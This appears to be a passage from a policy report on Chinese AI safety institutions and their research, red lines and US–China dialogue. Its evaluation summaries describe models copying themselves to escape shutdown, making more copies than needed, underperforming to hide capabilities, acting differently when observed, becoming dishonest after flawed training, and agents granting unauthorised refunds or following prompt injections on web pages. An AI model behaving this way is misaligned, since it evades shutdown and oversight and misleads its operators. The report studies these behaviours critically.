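The reward in the second stage was *r* = *r*(persuade) + 0.1 *r*(format) + 0.1 *r*(tag). The main term, *r*(persuade), rewarded the model for keeping to positions it strongly supports or opposes. The other two rewarded it for laying out its answers correctly.

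Liu and colleagues compared the trained models with the original versions of Alibaba's Qwen-2.5, using eight other models as persuaders. The average shift in opinion fell from 3.29 to 1.68 (49%) in the 32-billion-parameter model. They report a fall from 3.56 to 1.34 (62%) in the 7-billion-parameter model, but the eight results for the original version average 3.33, which would make the reduction about 60%. The error hardly changes the conclusion that the method works on this test.

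It is harder to judge how much the training reduced the models' capabilities. The report states that performance held up on HumanEval, a coding test, and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, but it doesn't give the scores. It also doesn't report a test of whether the trained models still change their answers when given a good argument. This matters for safety because a model that has learned to defend its positions might resist legitimate correction as well as manipulation.

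### Deception

In the deception experiments, Liu and colleagues studied how dishonesty can arise by accident. They gave four open-weight models further training on data that contained errors. The models became more likely to make statements that contradicted what they otherwise appeared to believe, including on subjects unrelated to the errors. Subtle errors often increased dishonesty as much as obvious ones. Training on feedback from biased users had a similar effect.

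Even when only 1% of the training examples contained errors, the measured rate of dishonesty was about 30 percentage points above the original level for Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and 24 points above it for Seed-OSS. Part of that increase might come from the additional training itself. The team describes a control group that received no faulty data, which would show whether this was the case, but its discussion gives no result for that group.

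Cleaner data reduced the dishonesty but didn't eliminate it. The report describes data cleaning as "effective" in one summary but as insufficient in its detailed analysis, which is closer to the evidence.

The 2025 edition tested whether models can deliberately underperform to hide their capabilities, and found that models that were better at reasoning and following instructions were more prone to this. Some advanced reasoning models also behaved somewhat differently when they appeared to be under observation. Because the framework assigns zones based on test results, a model that hides its abilities could be placed in the green zone when it belongs in yellow or red. This error would be most likely for the most capable models, whose ratings matter most.

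### Self-replication

Liu and colleagues ran the self-replication test on 21 older models and variants, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, none of which is among the 13 models on the report's main list. Each ran as an agent responsible for an online service in a simulated data centre, under a continuing threat of shutdown. The team recorded whether the agent copied itself and whether a copy ended up safe from the threat.

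Most of the models made copies, but 14 of the 21 never escaped the threat. Claude 3.7 Sonnet escaped most often, in 70% of attempts. Several models made far more copies than they needed. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, made more than three in 90% of attempts. Others kept adding copies where the shutdowns were happening.

This is reasonable evidence that some models from 2025 could copy a running service in a data centre, but weaker evidence that they were trying to survive. The agents' job was to keep the service available, so making copies was partly a way of doing what their operators had asked. The excess copies are more worrying because the task did not call for them.

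### SafeWork-R1 and the laboratory's safety tools

The laboratory's most direct attempt to follow the AI-45° Law is *SafeWork-R1* (2025), a model that reasons about text and images. Its developers trained it with SafeLadder, a method that applies reinforcement learning in stages after basic training. At each stage, "verifiers" score the model's answers against several principles, including safety. A correct but dangerous answer should therefore receive a lower reward than one that is correct and safe.

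Some of the safeguards work while the model is in use. The model can search for information and reconsider its answer before giving it. A second system can steer its responses towards approved values, and users can edit its written reasoning to correct a mistake. These safeguards help only if whoever runs the model keeps them on.

The developers claim that SafeWork-R1 shows safety and capability rising together. A researcher's project page, *ai safety*, makes the more modest claim that the model "substantially outperforms" its base model on safety tests and remains "competitive" on general ones. "Competitive" could mean a small gain, no change or a small loss. Even clear gains on both would show only that safety and capability can improve together in one model, not that they had improved equally, as the law requires.

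SafeWork-R1 is one of a set of projects that Zhou announced at the 2025 World AI Conference. SafeWork-T1 is a platform for training such models faster, and SafeWork-V1 explores mathematical proofs that code written by AI agents does what it should. These proofs could give much stronger assurance than tests, but only for properties that someone can state precisely.

The laboratory has also released software that lets others repeat its safety tests. DeepSafe runs models through more than 25 test datasets, including those used in the risk reports, and its companion DeepScan helps diagnose why a model fails. Some of the laboratory's researchers also create benchmarks. Jing Shao, a senior author of the 2026 risk report, co-wrote SALAD-Bench (2024), which organises safety questions into a hierarchy of topics. Public tools make the laboratory's results easier to check, but they also let developers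 train their models to pass the tests. It is unconfirmed what Shu'an, the laboratory's 2026 safety platform, covers or whether it builds on these tools.

### Agents that improve themselves

All of these tests measure a model at one point in time, but an AI agent can change after testing. It may save records of past successes and consult them later, or write new tools and add them to its collection. Liu and colleagues call it "misevolution" when such changes gradually make an agent less safe.

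In their first experiment, on memory, the researchers gave 11 models a record of past actions and the feedback on them, followed by a new request. The 40 cases covered sales, customer service, medicine and finance. For instance, an agent might see that offering refunds had earned good ratings, and then offer one nobody had authorised. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged whether each response was safe.

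A second experiment tested, in 371 cases, whether agents would use code from the internet that contained malicious instructions. In both experiments, the team also tried adding an explicit safety reminder. The table gives the percentage of unsafe outcomes, with the memory results averaged over the four fields.

| Model | Without memory | With memory | With memory and reminder | Malicious code | Malicious code, with reminder |
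|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 86 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 62.5 | 32.5 | 84 | 21 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.5 | 77.5 | 37.5 | 95 | 3 |
| Grok-4 | 12.5 | 75 | 57.5 | 94 | 70 |
| GLM-4.7 | 20 | 80 | 52.5 | 93 | 60 |
| Qwen3-235B | 10 | 67.5 | 57.5 | 94 | Not reported |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 12.5 | 75 | 62.5 | 82 | 66 |
| Kimi-K2 | 15 | 65 | 65 | 88 | 87 |
| Doubao 1.8 | 20 | 77.5 | 67.5 | 88 | 83 |
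| Qwen3-max | 12.5 | 72.5 | 70 | 94 | 65 |
| Seed-OSS | 12.5 | 77.5 | 82.5 | 89 | 89 |

Ten of the 11 models became much less safe once they had a memory to draw on. The change was greatest in customer service, where all ten models' rate of unsafe responses rose from 10% or less to at least 90%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no unsafe responses in the memory cases, so the problem is avoidable, but it was nearly as likely as the others to use malicious code. The reminder helped some models a lot but had no effect on others. In a third experiment, agents that reused tools they had made themselves produced unsafe outcomes in 24% to 56% of 25 cases.

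These results weaken any safety rating based on a model's behaviour before release. A model could earn a green rating and become unsafe after a few weeks of use, so the framework's call for continuous monitoring matters. *R²AI* similarly argues that safety has to develop continuously alongside a system's intelligence.

The memory experiment has limits. Each field had about ten cases, so a single response moves a score by about ten percentage points. The agents were also given prepared histories instead of building up their own over months of work. Most importantly, the experiments changed an agent's memory and tools but not the underlying model's parameters. They therefore do not show whether alignment would survive if an AI system repeatedly retrained itself, which is the kind of self-improvement that Yang and colleagues count among their red lines.

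In a more realistic experiment, agents did change themselves, and fewer attacks on them succeeded afterwards. Liu and colleagues let agents built on OpenClaw spend 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. OpenClaw agents keep their basic instructions in a file called SOUL, which they can rewrite. The team then exposed four models to 30 attacks that used hidden or misleading instructions on web pages, once with the original file and once with a rewritten one. Successful attacks fell from 16 to 10 for Qwen3-32B, from 7 to 4 for DeepSeek-V3.2, and by one for each of the other two models.

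The evidence is too narrow to support Liu and colleagues' conclusion that this kind of self-modification preserves safety. All four models used the same rewritten file, which came from a single agent running on MiniMax-M2.1. The experiment therefore shows that one agent wrote itself better instructions, but another might have written worse ones. Moltbook was also an unusually favourable setting. About a third of its 100 most popular posts discussed safety awareness, which the team takes as a sign of human interference. An agent that learned its habits from a less security-minded community could become less safe. Agents that started with strict safety instructions were much less inclined to rewrite them.

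## The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) is older than the Shanghai laboratory and also builds large models. It has done much less technical work on severe risks, and its main contribution to AI safety has been bringing scientists together to discuss them. The red lines in the Shanghai laboratory's AI-45° Law come from a meeting that BAAI co-hosted in March 2024.

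### Founding, leaders and models

BAAI began work in November 2018. Around the same time, its two funders, the Beijing municipal government and the science ministry, announced the Zhiyuan Plan, which shares the academy's Chinese name. According to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, the plan called for a high-level joint laboratory, apparently BAAI, to study basic ethical questions and promote "indigenous innovation", meaning technology that China develops for itself.

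The founding chairman was Zhang Hongjiang, a former chief executive of the Chinese software company Kingsoft. Huang Tiejun, who co-wrote the 2021 paper on loss of control, was the academy's dean and had become chairman by March 2024. He is also a professor at Peking University. Wang Zhongyuan is the director.

BAAI became known for Wu Dao, a series of large models. In June 2021 it announced Wu Dao 2.0, which it said had 1.75 trillion parameters. Like Intern-S1-Pro, the model used only some of its parameters at a time, so its parameter count is a poor guide to the computing power it used. Tang Jie, who led the project, is also chief scientist of Zhipu AI, one of China's best-known model developers. The number of other companies that have grown out of the academy's work is unconfirmed.

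Emu is a newer family of models that work with images as well as text. ChinaTalk cites one of them, Emu3.5, as an example of BAAI's work on capabilities and sees no connection between the model and safety.

### Budget, staff and computing power

BAAI's annual budget, headcount and number of chips are unconfirmed, though some of these figures may well be public. The budgets of the Beijing science commission and the science ministry might list grants to the academy, and technical papers on Emu might state how many chips it took to train the models.

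A November 2021 article on the state news site news.cn reviewed BAAI's first three years and listed large-scale computing infrastructure among its achievements. This is evidence that the academy had substantial computing power of its own by then, but the size of the infrastructure is unconfirmed. A 2021 figure would also be a poor guide to BAAI's current computing power, because AI chips have improved greatly since then and the United States has restricted sales to the academy.

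### What FlagEval tests

FlagEval, BAAI's open-source testing platform, mostly measures capabilities, such as how well a model understands and reasons about a text. In 2024 it also had a "Safety and values" part with 17 categories. Elmgren and Guest reproduce all 17 in a table, sorted into four groups.

| Group | Categories | Example of what BAAI wants from a model |
|---|---|---|
| State, ideology and social order | National image; homeland, economic, social, ideological, cultural and political security | Avoid attacks on the socialist market economy |
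| Computer security | Cyber security | Refuse instructions that endanger a network |
| Harm to people | Crime; physical and mental harm; privacy and property; discrimination | Avoid disclosing bank account numbers |
| Morality | Ethical dilemmas; social morality; family virtues; personal integrity; professional ethics | Encourage thrifty household management |

Seven of the 17 categories are about protecting the state, its ideology or the social order. Cyber security is the closest to a frontier risk. No category is specifically about biological or chemical weapons, though a question about making a poison could fall under crime. Persuasion and self-copying, which matter for loss of control, are also missing.

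Under BAAI's category descriptions, a model should avoid producing harmful text, and in many categories it should also recognise a harmful request and respond with a warning or "positive guidance". A bare refusal might therefore earn less than full marks. It is unconfirmed who or what judges the answers and how FlagEval combines the results into a score. If all 17 categories counted equally, for example, a model that failed every cyber security question and passed everything else would still score 94%.

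A more basic limitation is that these categories concern what a model will say. Tests for frontier risks also have to measure what it can do, since someone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards. A model that refuses to write malicious code would score well on FlagEval even if it could write such code expertly after a little retraining.

Singer and colleagues found in 2025 that some evaluations by BAAI, Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT resemble foreign tests for catastrophic risks, such as tests of whether a model can advise users on making dangerous chemicals. They described the three institutions together, so this isn't good evidence that BAAI itself runs such a test. They also found the quality of the evaluations hard to judge.

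### Research and standards

Apart from FlagEval, Elmgren and Guest consider the 2021 paper by Huang, Gao Wen and their colleagues the most important technical work. It proposes several ways to keep very capable AI under control. One is to build systems that work more like the human brain, which might make them easier to understand. Another is to "endow AGI with human values" through evolutionary algorithms, which create many variants of a program and keep the most successful. The paper also recommends standardising parts of AI development and increasing cooperation between countries.

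Huang and his co-authors repeatedly link the danger to AI becoming conscious. They see no need to worry while AI is weak and controllable, but think it may stop obeying once it surpasses people in every ability and has consciousness. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner who often warns about loss of control, does not think consciousness is necessary. If Bengio is right, a system could become dangerous without showing any sign of consciousness, and researchers waiting for such a sign would miss the danger. Elmgren and Guest think the two sides may just be using the word differently, since "consciousness" could also mean that a system knows it is an AI and understands its situation.

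The paper is weak evidence of safety research at BAAI because Huang did not list the academy as his affiliation. FlagEval is therefore the academy's main technical contribution to safety up to late 2024, though most of it has little to do with severe risks. It is unconfirmed whether BAAI has a dedicated safety centre or how many of its researchers work on safety.

BAAI also helps write standards, and by late 2024 it had contributed to at least three Chinese national ones. Two set general requirements and evaluation methods for large models, and it is unconfirmed whether either covers safety. The third is about compressing neural networks and probably doesn't cover safety. Lin Yonghua, BAAI's vice president and chief engineer, chaired a group at the IEEE, a professional association of engineers, that was drafting an international standard for evaluating language models. Safety is one of four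 principles behind that standard, along with versatility, intelligence and efficiency.

In October 2023 BAAI, represented by Huang, became one of two vice-chairs of an expert committee on AI security and governance, alongside Shanghai AI Laboratory. The committee later published the first Chinese-language text collection with official state backing. A text collection is mainly useful for training models, so the committee was helping to develop AI despite having *anquan* in its name.

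### Principles and conferences

In 2019, well before ChatGPT, BAAI brought together the universities and companies behind the Beijing AI Principles, among them Peking University, Tsinghua and an industry body whose members include Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent. The principles call for "continuous efforts" to make AI more controllable and for research on the potential risks of AGI and superintelligence. They are broad, but few institutions anywhere were willing to mention superintelligence in a public statement at the time.

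The academy's annual conference may be the most prestigious AI conference in China. In 2023 and 2024 it had a forum on AI safety. Speakers in those years included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Chris Olah of Anthropic, Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley.

The sessions dealt with risks from the most capable models. One topic was *scalable oversight*, which aims to help people judge a model's answers, for example by using other AI systems. Developers often train models on human judgments, but this breaks down once the work is too complex for people to judge on their own. The sessions also covered *responsible scaling policies*, companies' frameworks for managing severe risks from their own models.

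It is unconfirmed whether the conference held a safety forum in 2025 or 2026.

### The Beijing dialogue of March 2024

BAAI hosted the second of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) on 10–11 March 2024 with the Safe AI Forum, then a project of the American research organisation FAR.AI. On the first day, the participants discussed technical research and possible regulation and agreed on a joint statement. On the second day, they presented it to senior Chinese officials and chief executives. The organisers' account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), describes the officials as enthusiastic but does not name them or mention any commitment.

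IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) names five limits, describes the list as incomplete, and leaves some key terms undefined.

| Red line | What no AI system should do | What is left open |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | Be able to copy or improve itself, or create a system of similar or greater ability, without explicit human approval and help | How specific the approval must be |
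| Power seeking | Act to increase its power and influence "unduly" | How much is undue |
| Assisting weapon development | Substantially increase people's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons convention | What counts as substantial |
| Cyberattacks | Be able to carry out attacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or similar harm | How large the losses must be |
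| Deception | Be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it could or would cross the other lines | How often is "consistently" |

The lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception apply to what a system *can* do. A model that has never attacked anyone could therefore cross the cyberattack line, and its developer would have to test it to find out. The deception line covers only attempts to hide how dangerous the system is, so an AI that lied to a customer about a refund would not cross it.

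The Shanghai laboratory's later tests show that these lines are hard to apply. In its self-replication experiment, operators asked the models to keep a service running, and most of the models copied themselves. Many of them crossed the line if approval has to be for the copying itself, but none did if the operators' request counts as approval.

The signatories also proposed ways to enforce the limits. Governments would register AI models and training runs above a certain size or capability, though the signatories did not specify the threshold. Countries would open their markets only to AI from places whose regulations passed an international audit. Developers would have to demonstrate that their systems won't cross a red line.

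### Who signed

The organisers' page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, marks 25 people as signatories, while Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* counts 24. About half of the signatories were Chinese. Zhang, Huang and Wang signed for BAAI. Other Chinese signatories included Andrew Yao and Xue Lan of Tsinghua and Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs. The foreign signatories included Bengio, Russell and Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner.

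Zhang Peng, chief executive of Zhipu, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, also signed. Neither had previously expressed much concern about frontier risks, according to AI Safety in China, so their signatures suggest the meeting reached people beyond those who usually raise such concerns. The newsletter also notes that the statement contains no binding requirements and didn't commit either company to specific safety measures.

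The signatories wanted AI developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety. Later that month, Zhang Hongjiang suggested a lower minimum of 10% or 15% for safety and security. He argued that makers of equipment for nuclear power plants spend 95% of their research and development money on safety, and that AI could lead to human extinction. BAAI develops AI, and three of its leaders signed the call for the higher target, but its own spending on safety is unconfirmed.

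The red lines influenced later discussions among scientists. At the next dialogue, in Venice in September 2024, participants proposed requiring developers to show their own governments that their systems won't cross lines such as those from Beijing, according to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*.

### The US Entity List

On 25 March 2025 the United States added BAAI to its Entity List, which restricts exports to organisations that it considers a risk to its national security or foreign policy. In *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), published in the Federal Register, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security accuses BAAI and a company called Beijing Innovation Wisdom Technology of acquiring and trying to acquire American items to support China's military modernisation. The bureau also claims that "these entities" developed large AI models and advanced computing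 chips for defence purposes.

The bureau makes one accusation against both organisations, so it is unclear whether it thinks that BAAI itself developed chips. Their listed addresses include rooms on the same floor of a Beijing office building, which suggests that they are connected but does not show what each of them did. The notice does not identify the models, the chips or the American items. By law, the government needs only "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that an organisation poses a risk, and it did not publish those facts.

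BAAI rejected the accusation, called the listing a "wrong decision without any factual basis" and asked for its withdrawal, according to MLex's *China's AI institute BAAI opposes US entity list inclusion* (2025). Cheng's *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List* (2025), in the state newspaper China Daily, reported that BAAI also pointed to its publicly accessible research and its participation in international dialogues on AI safety. Neither point disproves the accusation, because an army can use a published model and an institution can host safety meetings while also working for the military. But outsiders can't verify the American claim either.

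The academy also described itself as "a private non-profit scientific research institution" in a statement quoted in ABC News' *US adds Chinese tech firms to its export control list*. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* includes BAAI among research institutions that get most or all of their funding from the Chinese state, so "private" may refer to its legal form.

### The effect on chips and collaboration

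Sellers now need a licence to supply BAAI with any item subject to US export rules, and officials refuse such licences by default. The restriction also covers some foreign-made goods, so the academy can't easily get around it by buying from a third country. The US government had already restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China as a whole, so the listing probably matters most for less advanced chips and other equipment and software that Chinese buyers could otherwise still get. The number of chips the academy already owned is unconfirmed, as is whether it has since switched to Chinese ones.

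The listing may last a long time because a committee of US government departments can add an organisation by majority vote but must vote unanimously to remove one.

The rules restrict the supply of goods, software and technology, so American scientists can still meet BAAI's researchers and discuss published work. Joint technical projects are harder. For instance, an American laboratory would probably need a licence to give BAAI unpublished software for testing dangerous capabilities. Some institutions may avoid the academy altogether to reduce their legal risk. The US government added Zhipu to the same list in January 2025 (Federal Register, 2025). Two of the Chinese organisations whose leaders signed the Beijing statement were under American restrictions about a year later.

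### Safety inside a capability mission

In 2026, ChinaTalk described safety as one function within BAAI's much broader mission. The academy's published work supports this. Its best-known products are models, most of FlagEval measures capabilities, and even the safety part of FlagEval is mostly about political content and morality. Elmgren and Guest reached a similar view in 2024. They recommended BAAI to foreign safety institutes as a partner for international cooperation, but preferred Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT for evaluations.

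A small share of the academy's resources could still have a large effect, because a two-day meeting costs far less than training a model. BAAI's work on capabilities may also help it bring people together, because chief executives and officials have good reasons to attend an event held by a leading model builder and might ignore the same invitation from a small safety organisation.

There is less evidence of this role after 2024. BAAI joined the CnAISDA network in 2025. The July 2025 dialogue took place in Shanghai, where the Safe AI Forum's partners were Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute. The Safe AI Forum held the 2026 dialogue in London with an Oxford University research group, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). The hosts usually change with the city, and BAAI had not hosted the Venice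 meeting six months before its listing either, so its absence as a host in 2025 and 2026 doesn't mean that it lost its place because of the Entity List. It is unconfirmed whether anyone from BAAI signed the 2025 or 2026 statement.

Whether BAAI tests its own models is a better measure of how seriously it takes the Beijing statement. Its leaders agreed that developers should have to show that their systems won't cross the red lines. The academy has since released new models, including Emu3.5, but it is unconfirmed whether it has tested any of them against those lines.

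## The China AI Safety and Development Association

BAAI and Shanghai AI Laboratory are two of the eight institutions behind CnAISDA, which gives foreign governments and researchers a single Chinese organisation to talk to. It is much less clear whether the association affects how China itself handles AI risks.

### From Bletchley to Paris

The model for CnAISDA came from abroad. In November 2023 Britain held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park and, despite some controversy, invited China. A vice minister of science and technology led the Chinese delegation of academics. China signed the summit's declaration, which warned that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The British and American governments announced the first two AI safety institutes there. Singer and colleagues, who based their history of CnAISDA on dozens of interviews, found that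 these announcements made some of China's leading AI experts want an institute of their own.

China soon had a practical reason to create an AI safety institute. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, a group of governments that did not include China agreed to link their institutes in an international network. The network had ten members when it first met in San Francisco that November. Chinese experts attended some of the meetings, but China had no institute that could join. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) lists three explanations for China's absence that observers had discussed in private. Bureaucratic friction may have delayed a Chinese institute, the organisers may have wanted only like-minded countries, or Chinese officials may have feared the embarrassment of founding an institute and then not being invited. It is unclear which is right.

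Several groups in China were meanwhile competing for the role. At BAAI's conference in June 2024, Chinese panellists responded warmly to the idea of a Chinese institute after comments by Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who campaigns on AI risk. That month Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network". A new AI safety body opened in Shanghai in July, and Zeng's Beijing-AISI followed in September. In a speech at the United Nations that month, Zeng showed a slide that mentioned a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". An anonymous website used the same Chinese name.

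Neither city's new body became the national institute, and neither was on CnAISDA's list of members when its website appeared in early 2025. Zeng is still one of CnAISDA's leading figures, through his post at the Academy of Sciences. Singer and colleagues think a network spared the government from choosing one institution over the others. That fits the outcome, but Canada, France and India had also divided the work among existing organisations, so China may simply have copied a convenient design.

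CnAISDA debuted on 11 February 2025 at an official side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University chaired the event, according to *“China AI Development and Safety Association” Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025), by the university's Institute for AI International Governance. More than 60 experts took part. The theme was progress in AI and its applications, and some of the talks had little to do with severe risks. Hu Guodong, who runs a laboratory at the industry ministry, for example, spoke about AI in farming, business and health care.

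The document that CnAISDA presented in Paris covers danger more fully. It contains six proposals for international cooperation, with the United Nations as the central forum and safety institutes sharing their best practices. The English text calls for scientists and governments to "set early warning thresholds" for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. The Chinese text calls only for early warnings about such systems and doesn't mention thresholds. The English version is more demanding because setting a threshold means deciding in advance when a model is too dangerous. Neither version proposes a specific threshold, a deadline or a sum of money.

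### Two names

The Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, translates as "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". The English name uses "association" instead of "network", omits "research", and puts safety before development.

Singer and colleagues suspect the change of order is deliberate, with safety first for foreigners and development first at home. They also suggest that "association" may help avoid confusion with the international network of safety institutes. Both explanations are plausible, but the English name varied at first. Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, called the organisation a "network" in a newspaper article about the launch, and Tsinghua's report on the Paris event used both word orders.

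The organisation's Chinese name describes it better than its English one. In 2025 its website was only in English, which suggests it was mainly meant for foreigners.

### Members and leading figures

The eight members are Tsinghua University, Peking University, BAAI, Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, CAICT, and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID). CAICT and CCID belong to the industry ministry.

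CCID is a surprising member because it has little connection with AI safety. It provides research and support for industry and coordinates more than 20 organisations, including the China Semiconductor Industry Association. Singer and colleagues suggest that CCID may do administrative work for CnAISDA, as it seems to do for industry bodies, or that it may represent the interests of AI developers and balance the members who worry more about safety.

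Tsinghua is the centre of the network. CnAISDA's address and telephone number are both at the university, and so are the three people most closely associated with it:

- **Andrew Yao** provides scientific authority. He heads Tsinghua's College of AI and received a public letter of praise from President Xi Jinping in 2024. He also co-founded the International Dialogues on AI Safety. At their London meeting in April 2026, the participants warned that people with limited technical skills might be able to use some state-level cyberattack methods within a year, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤：防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026).
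- **Xue Lan** connects the group to domestic policy. Besides advising the State Council, he chaired the advisory body that wrote the science ministry's 2021 ethical norms for AI. He was also the main drafter of a Chinese paper that describes AI safety as a global public good.
- **Fu Ying** is the main public spokesperson, although CnAISDA's website did not list her in 2025. She leads Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), which has long held unofficial talks on AI with American think tanks.

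These three sometimes disagree with the foreign scientists they work with. In her article about the launch, Fu defended open-source AI against Yoshua Bengio's warning that releasing powerful models openly could lead to catastrophe. She accepted that open models may be easier to misuse, but argued that their transparency makes problems easier to find. Her position also suits Chinese industry, which produces many of the leading open models.

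In February 2025, CnAISDA's website named ten experts but gave none of them a specific role, and CnAISDA had not announced a director. Singer and colleagues reported in their June 2025 paper, and again in AI Frontiers later that year, that it lacked staff and a budget. No independent confirmation has turned up, and it is unconfirmed whether CnAISDA has since hired anyone or received money of its own. In July 2026 Tsinghua still described it as a "collaborative network" that brings together its members' resources, which suggests that little has changed.

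### Comparison with the British institute

The table compares CnAISDA with Britain's AI Security Institute and relies mainly on the work of Singer and colleagues.

| Function | British institute | CnAISDA |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Tests frontier models, for example for dangerous biological and hacking abilities | No tests of its own; Shanghai AI Laboratory, BAAI and CAICT test models under their own names |
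| Research | Does its own research, for example on "safety cases", which are structured arguments that a system is unlikely to cause catastrophe | No research team known; members do their own research |
| Advice | Belongs to the government and can advise it from within | Advising the government is one of its purposes, but the content of any advice is unconfirmed |
| Representation abroad | One task among several | The main task |

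Testing is the most important difference, because an institute that tests models can discover dangers that nobody has reported. CnAISDA could borrow testers from its members, but they might not get access to the most important models. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, sees little public evidence that Shanghai AI Laboratory can legally demand to test models from companies such as Alibaba or DeepSeek before release (in Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, a 2026 collection of conference reports).

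CnAISDA doesn't control its members' foreign contacts. Singapore, for example, has worked with one member, BAAI, on red-teaming, in which testers attack an AI system to find its weaknesses. It is unconfirmed whether CnAISDA has joined the international network of safety institutes that left China out in 2024.

### The company commitments

CnAISDA's first major public activity after Paris was a three-hour session on development and safety at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. According to Concordia AI, this was the first time a main session of the conference had focused explicitly on safety. Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, warned that people could use advanced AI to develop chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The most concrete result was a new version of the safety commitments that 17 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, had signed in December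 2024.

These commitments are voluntary. The first five, on safety teams, safety testing, data security, infrastructure security and transparency about models, stayed the same in 2025. In the sixth, companies had promised to advance research on frontier AI safety. In the new version, they also promise to prevent risks in "frontier fields" and to do more to assess how people might abuse AI in high-risk situations. A new seventh commitment is to take part in international discussions on AI safety.

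The new sixth commitment is broader but vaguer. It doesn't define frontier risks, so a company that tests whether its models help with fraud and one that tests whether they help with biological weapons could both claim to have kept it. It also drops the 2024 version's mention of AI agents and embodied AI. That is unfortunate because the Shanghai laboratory later found that most of the agents it tested became less safe once they had memory.

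Five companies joined in 2025: the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the telecoms company ZTE, and the cybersecurity companies Sangfor and Qi An-Xin. Concordia AI adds them to the original 17, for a total of 22, but AI Frontiers reports that DeepSeek was absent from the second round. Both may be right if the website kept the names from 2024 and DeepSeek did not sign the new version. DeepSeek's absence would matter more than the five additions, since none of them is best known for frontier models.

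It is unconfirmed whether any company has kept the commitments. CAICT began collecting examples of good practice in March 2025, and a website it launched with the industry alliance summarises 43 of them. Concordia AI found the summaries too generic to reveal much about what any one company does.

Chinese companies' record on a similar pledge is poor. Zhipu signed international safety commitments at the Seoul summit in 2024, and 01.AI and MiniMax signed in early 2025. Signatories promised to publish frameworks with specific risk thresholds. AI Frontiers reported later in 2025 that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the commitments, although it also described compliance elsewhere as patchy.

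CnAISDA deserves only part of the credit for the domestic commitments. CAICT's industry alliance released the first version of them two months before CnAISDA's launch, and CAICT still collects the information from companies. CnAISDA gave the second version prominence and some international attention.

### Activity in 2026

CnAISDA returned to the World AI Conference in July 2026 with a closed-door evening meeting on how to evaluate frontier AI, set standards and cooperate across borders. More than 70 people attended, according to *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026) by Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance. They included conference delegates from Britain, the United States, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea and India, as well as science officials from foreign embassies.

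Yao told the meeting that the three main kinds of risk from frontier AI are misuse, loss of control over long periods, and "cognitive erosion", presumably meaning that people who rely on AI may think less for themselves. He also described his Tsinghua team's progress on automated testing of frontier models. A researcher from Shanghai AI Laboratory presented a "Safety Capability Maturity Model". Maturity models usually grade how well developed an organisation's procedures are, so this one could eventually help compare companies.

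Member institutions, not CnAISDA, did the technical work on the programme. CnAISDA says it plans to advance research on safety evaluation, promote standards and strengthen exchanges with foreign institutes. The first two could become domestic functions, but CnAISDA announced no budget, timetable or new powers for them.

### The US–China AI dialogue

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports, citing people who attended, that the Chinese delegation dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. That November, the two governments agreed on the importance of human control over nuclear weapons, but held no further formal talks on AI risks for the next year and a half.

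Interest revived in 2026 after the American company Anthropic unveiled Mythos, a model whose hacking abilities alarmed both governments. In May, President Trump and President Xi agreed in Beijing to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. In September they agreed to add a channel for communicating about serious AI incidents, with the next exchange due by November. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that it was still unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what information the two sides would share.

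On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen nine days later. The Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough, as The Straits Times reported in *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Whether officials also held a separate session of the AI dialogue is unconfirmed.

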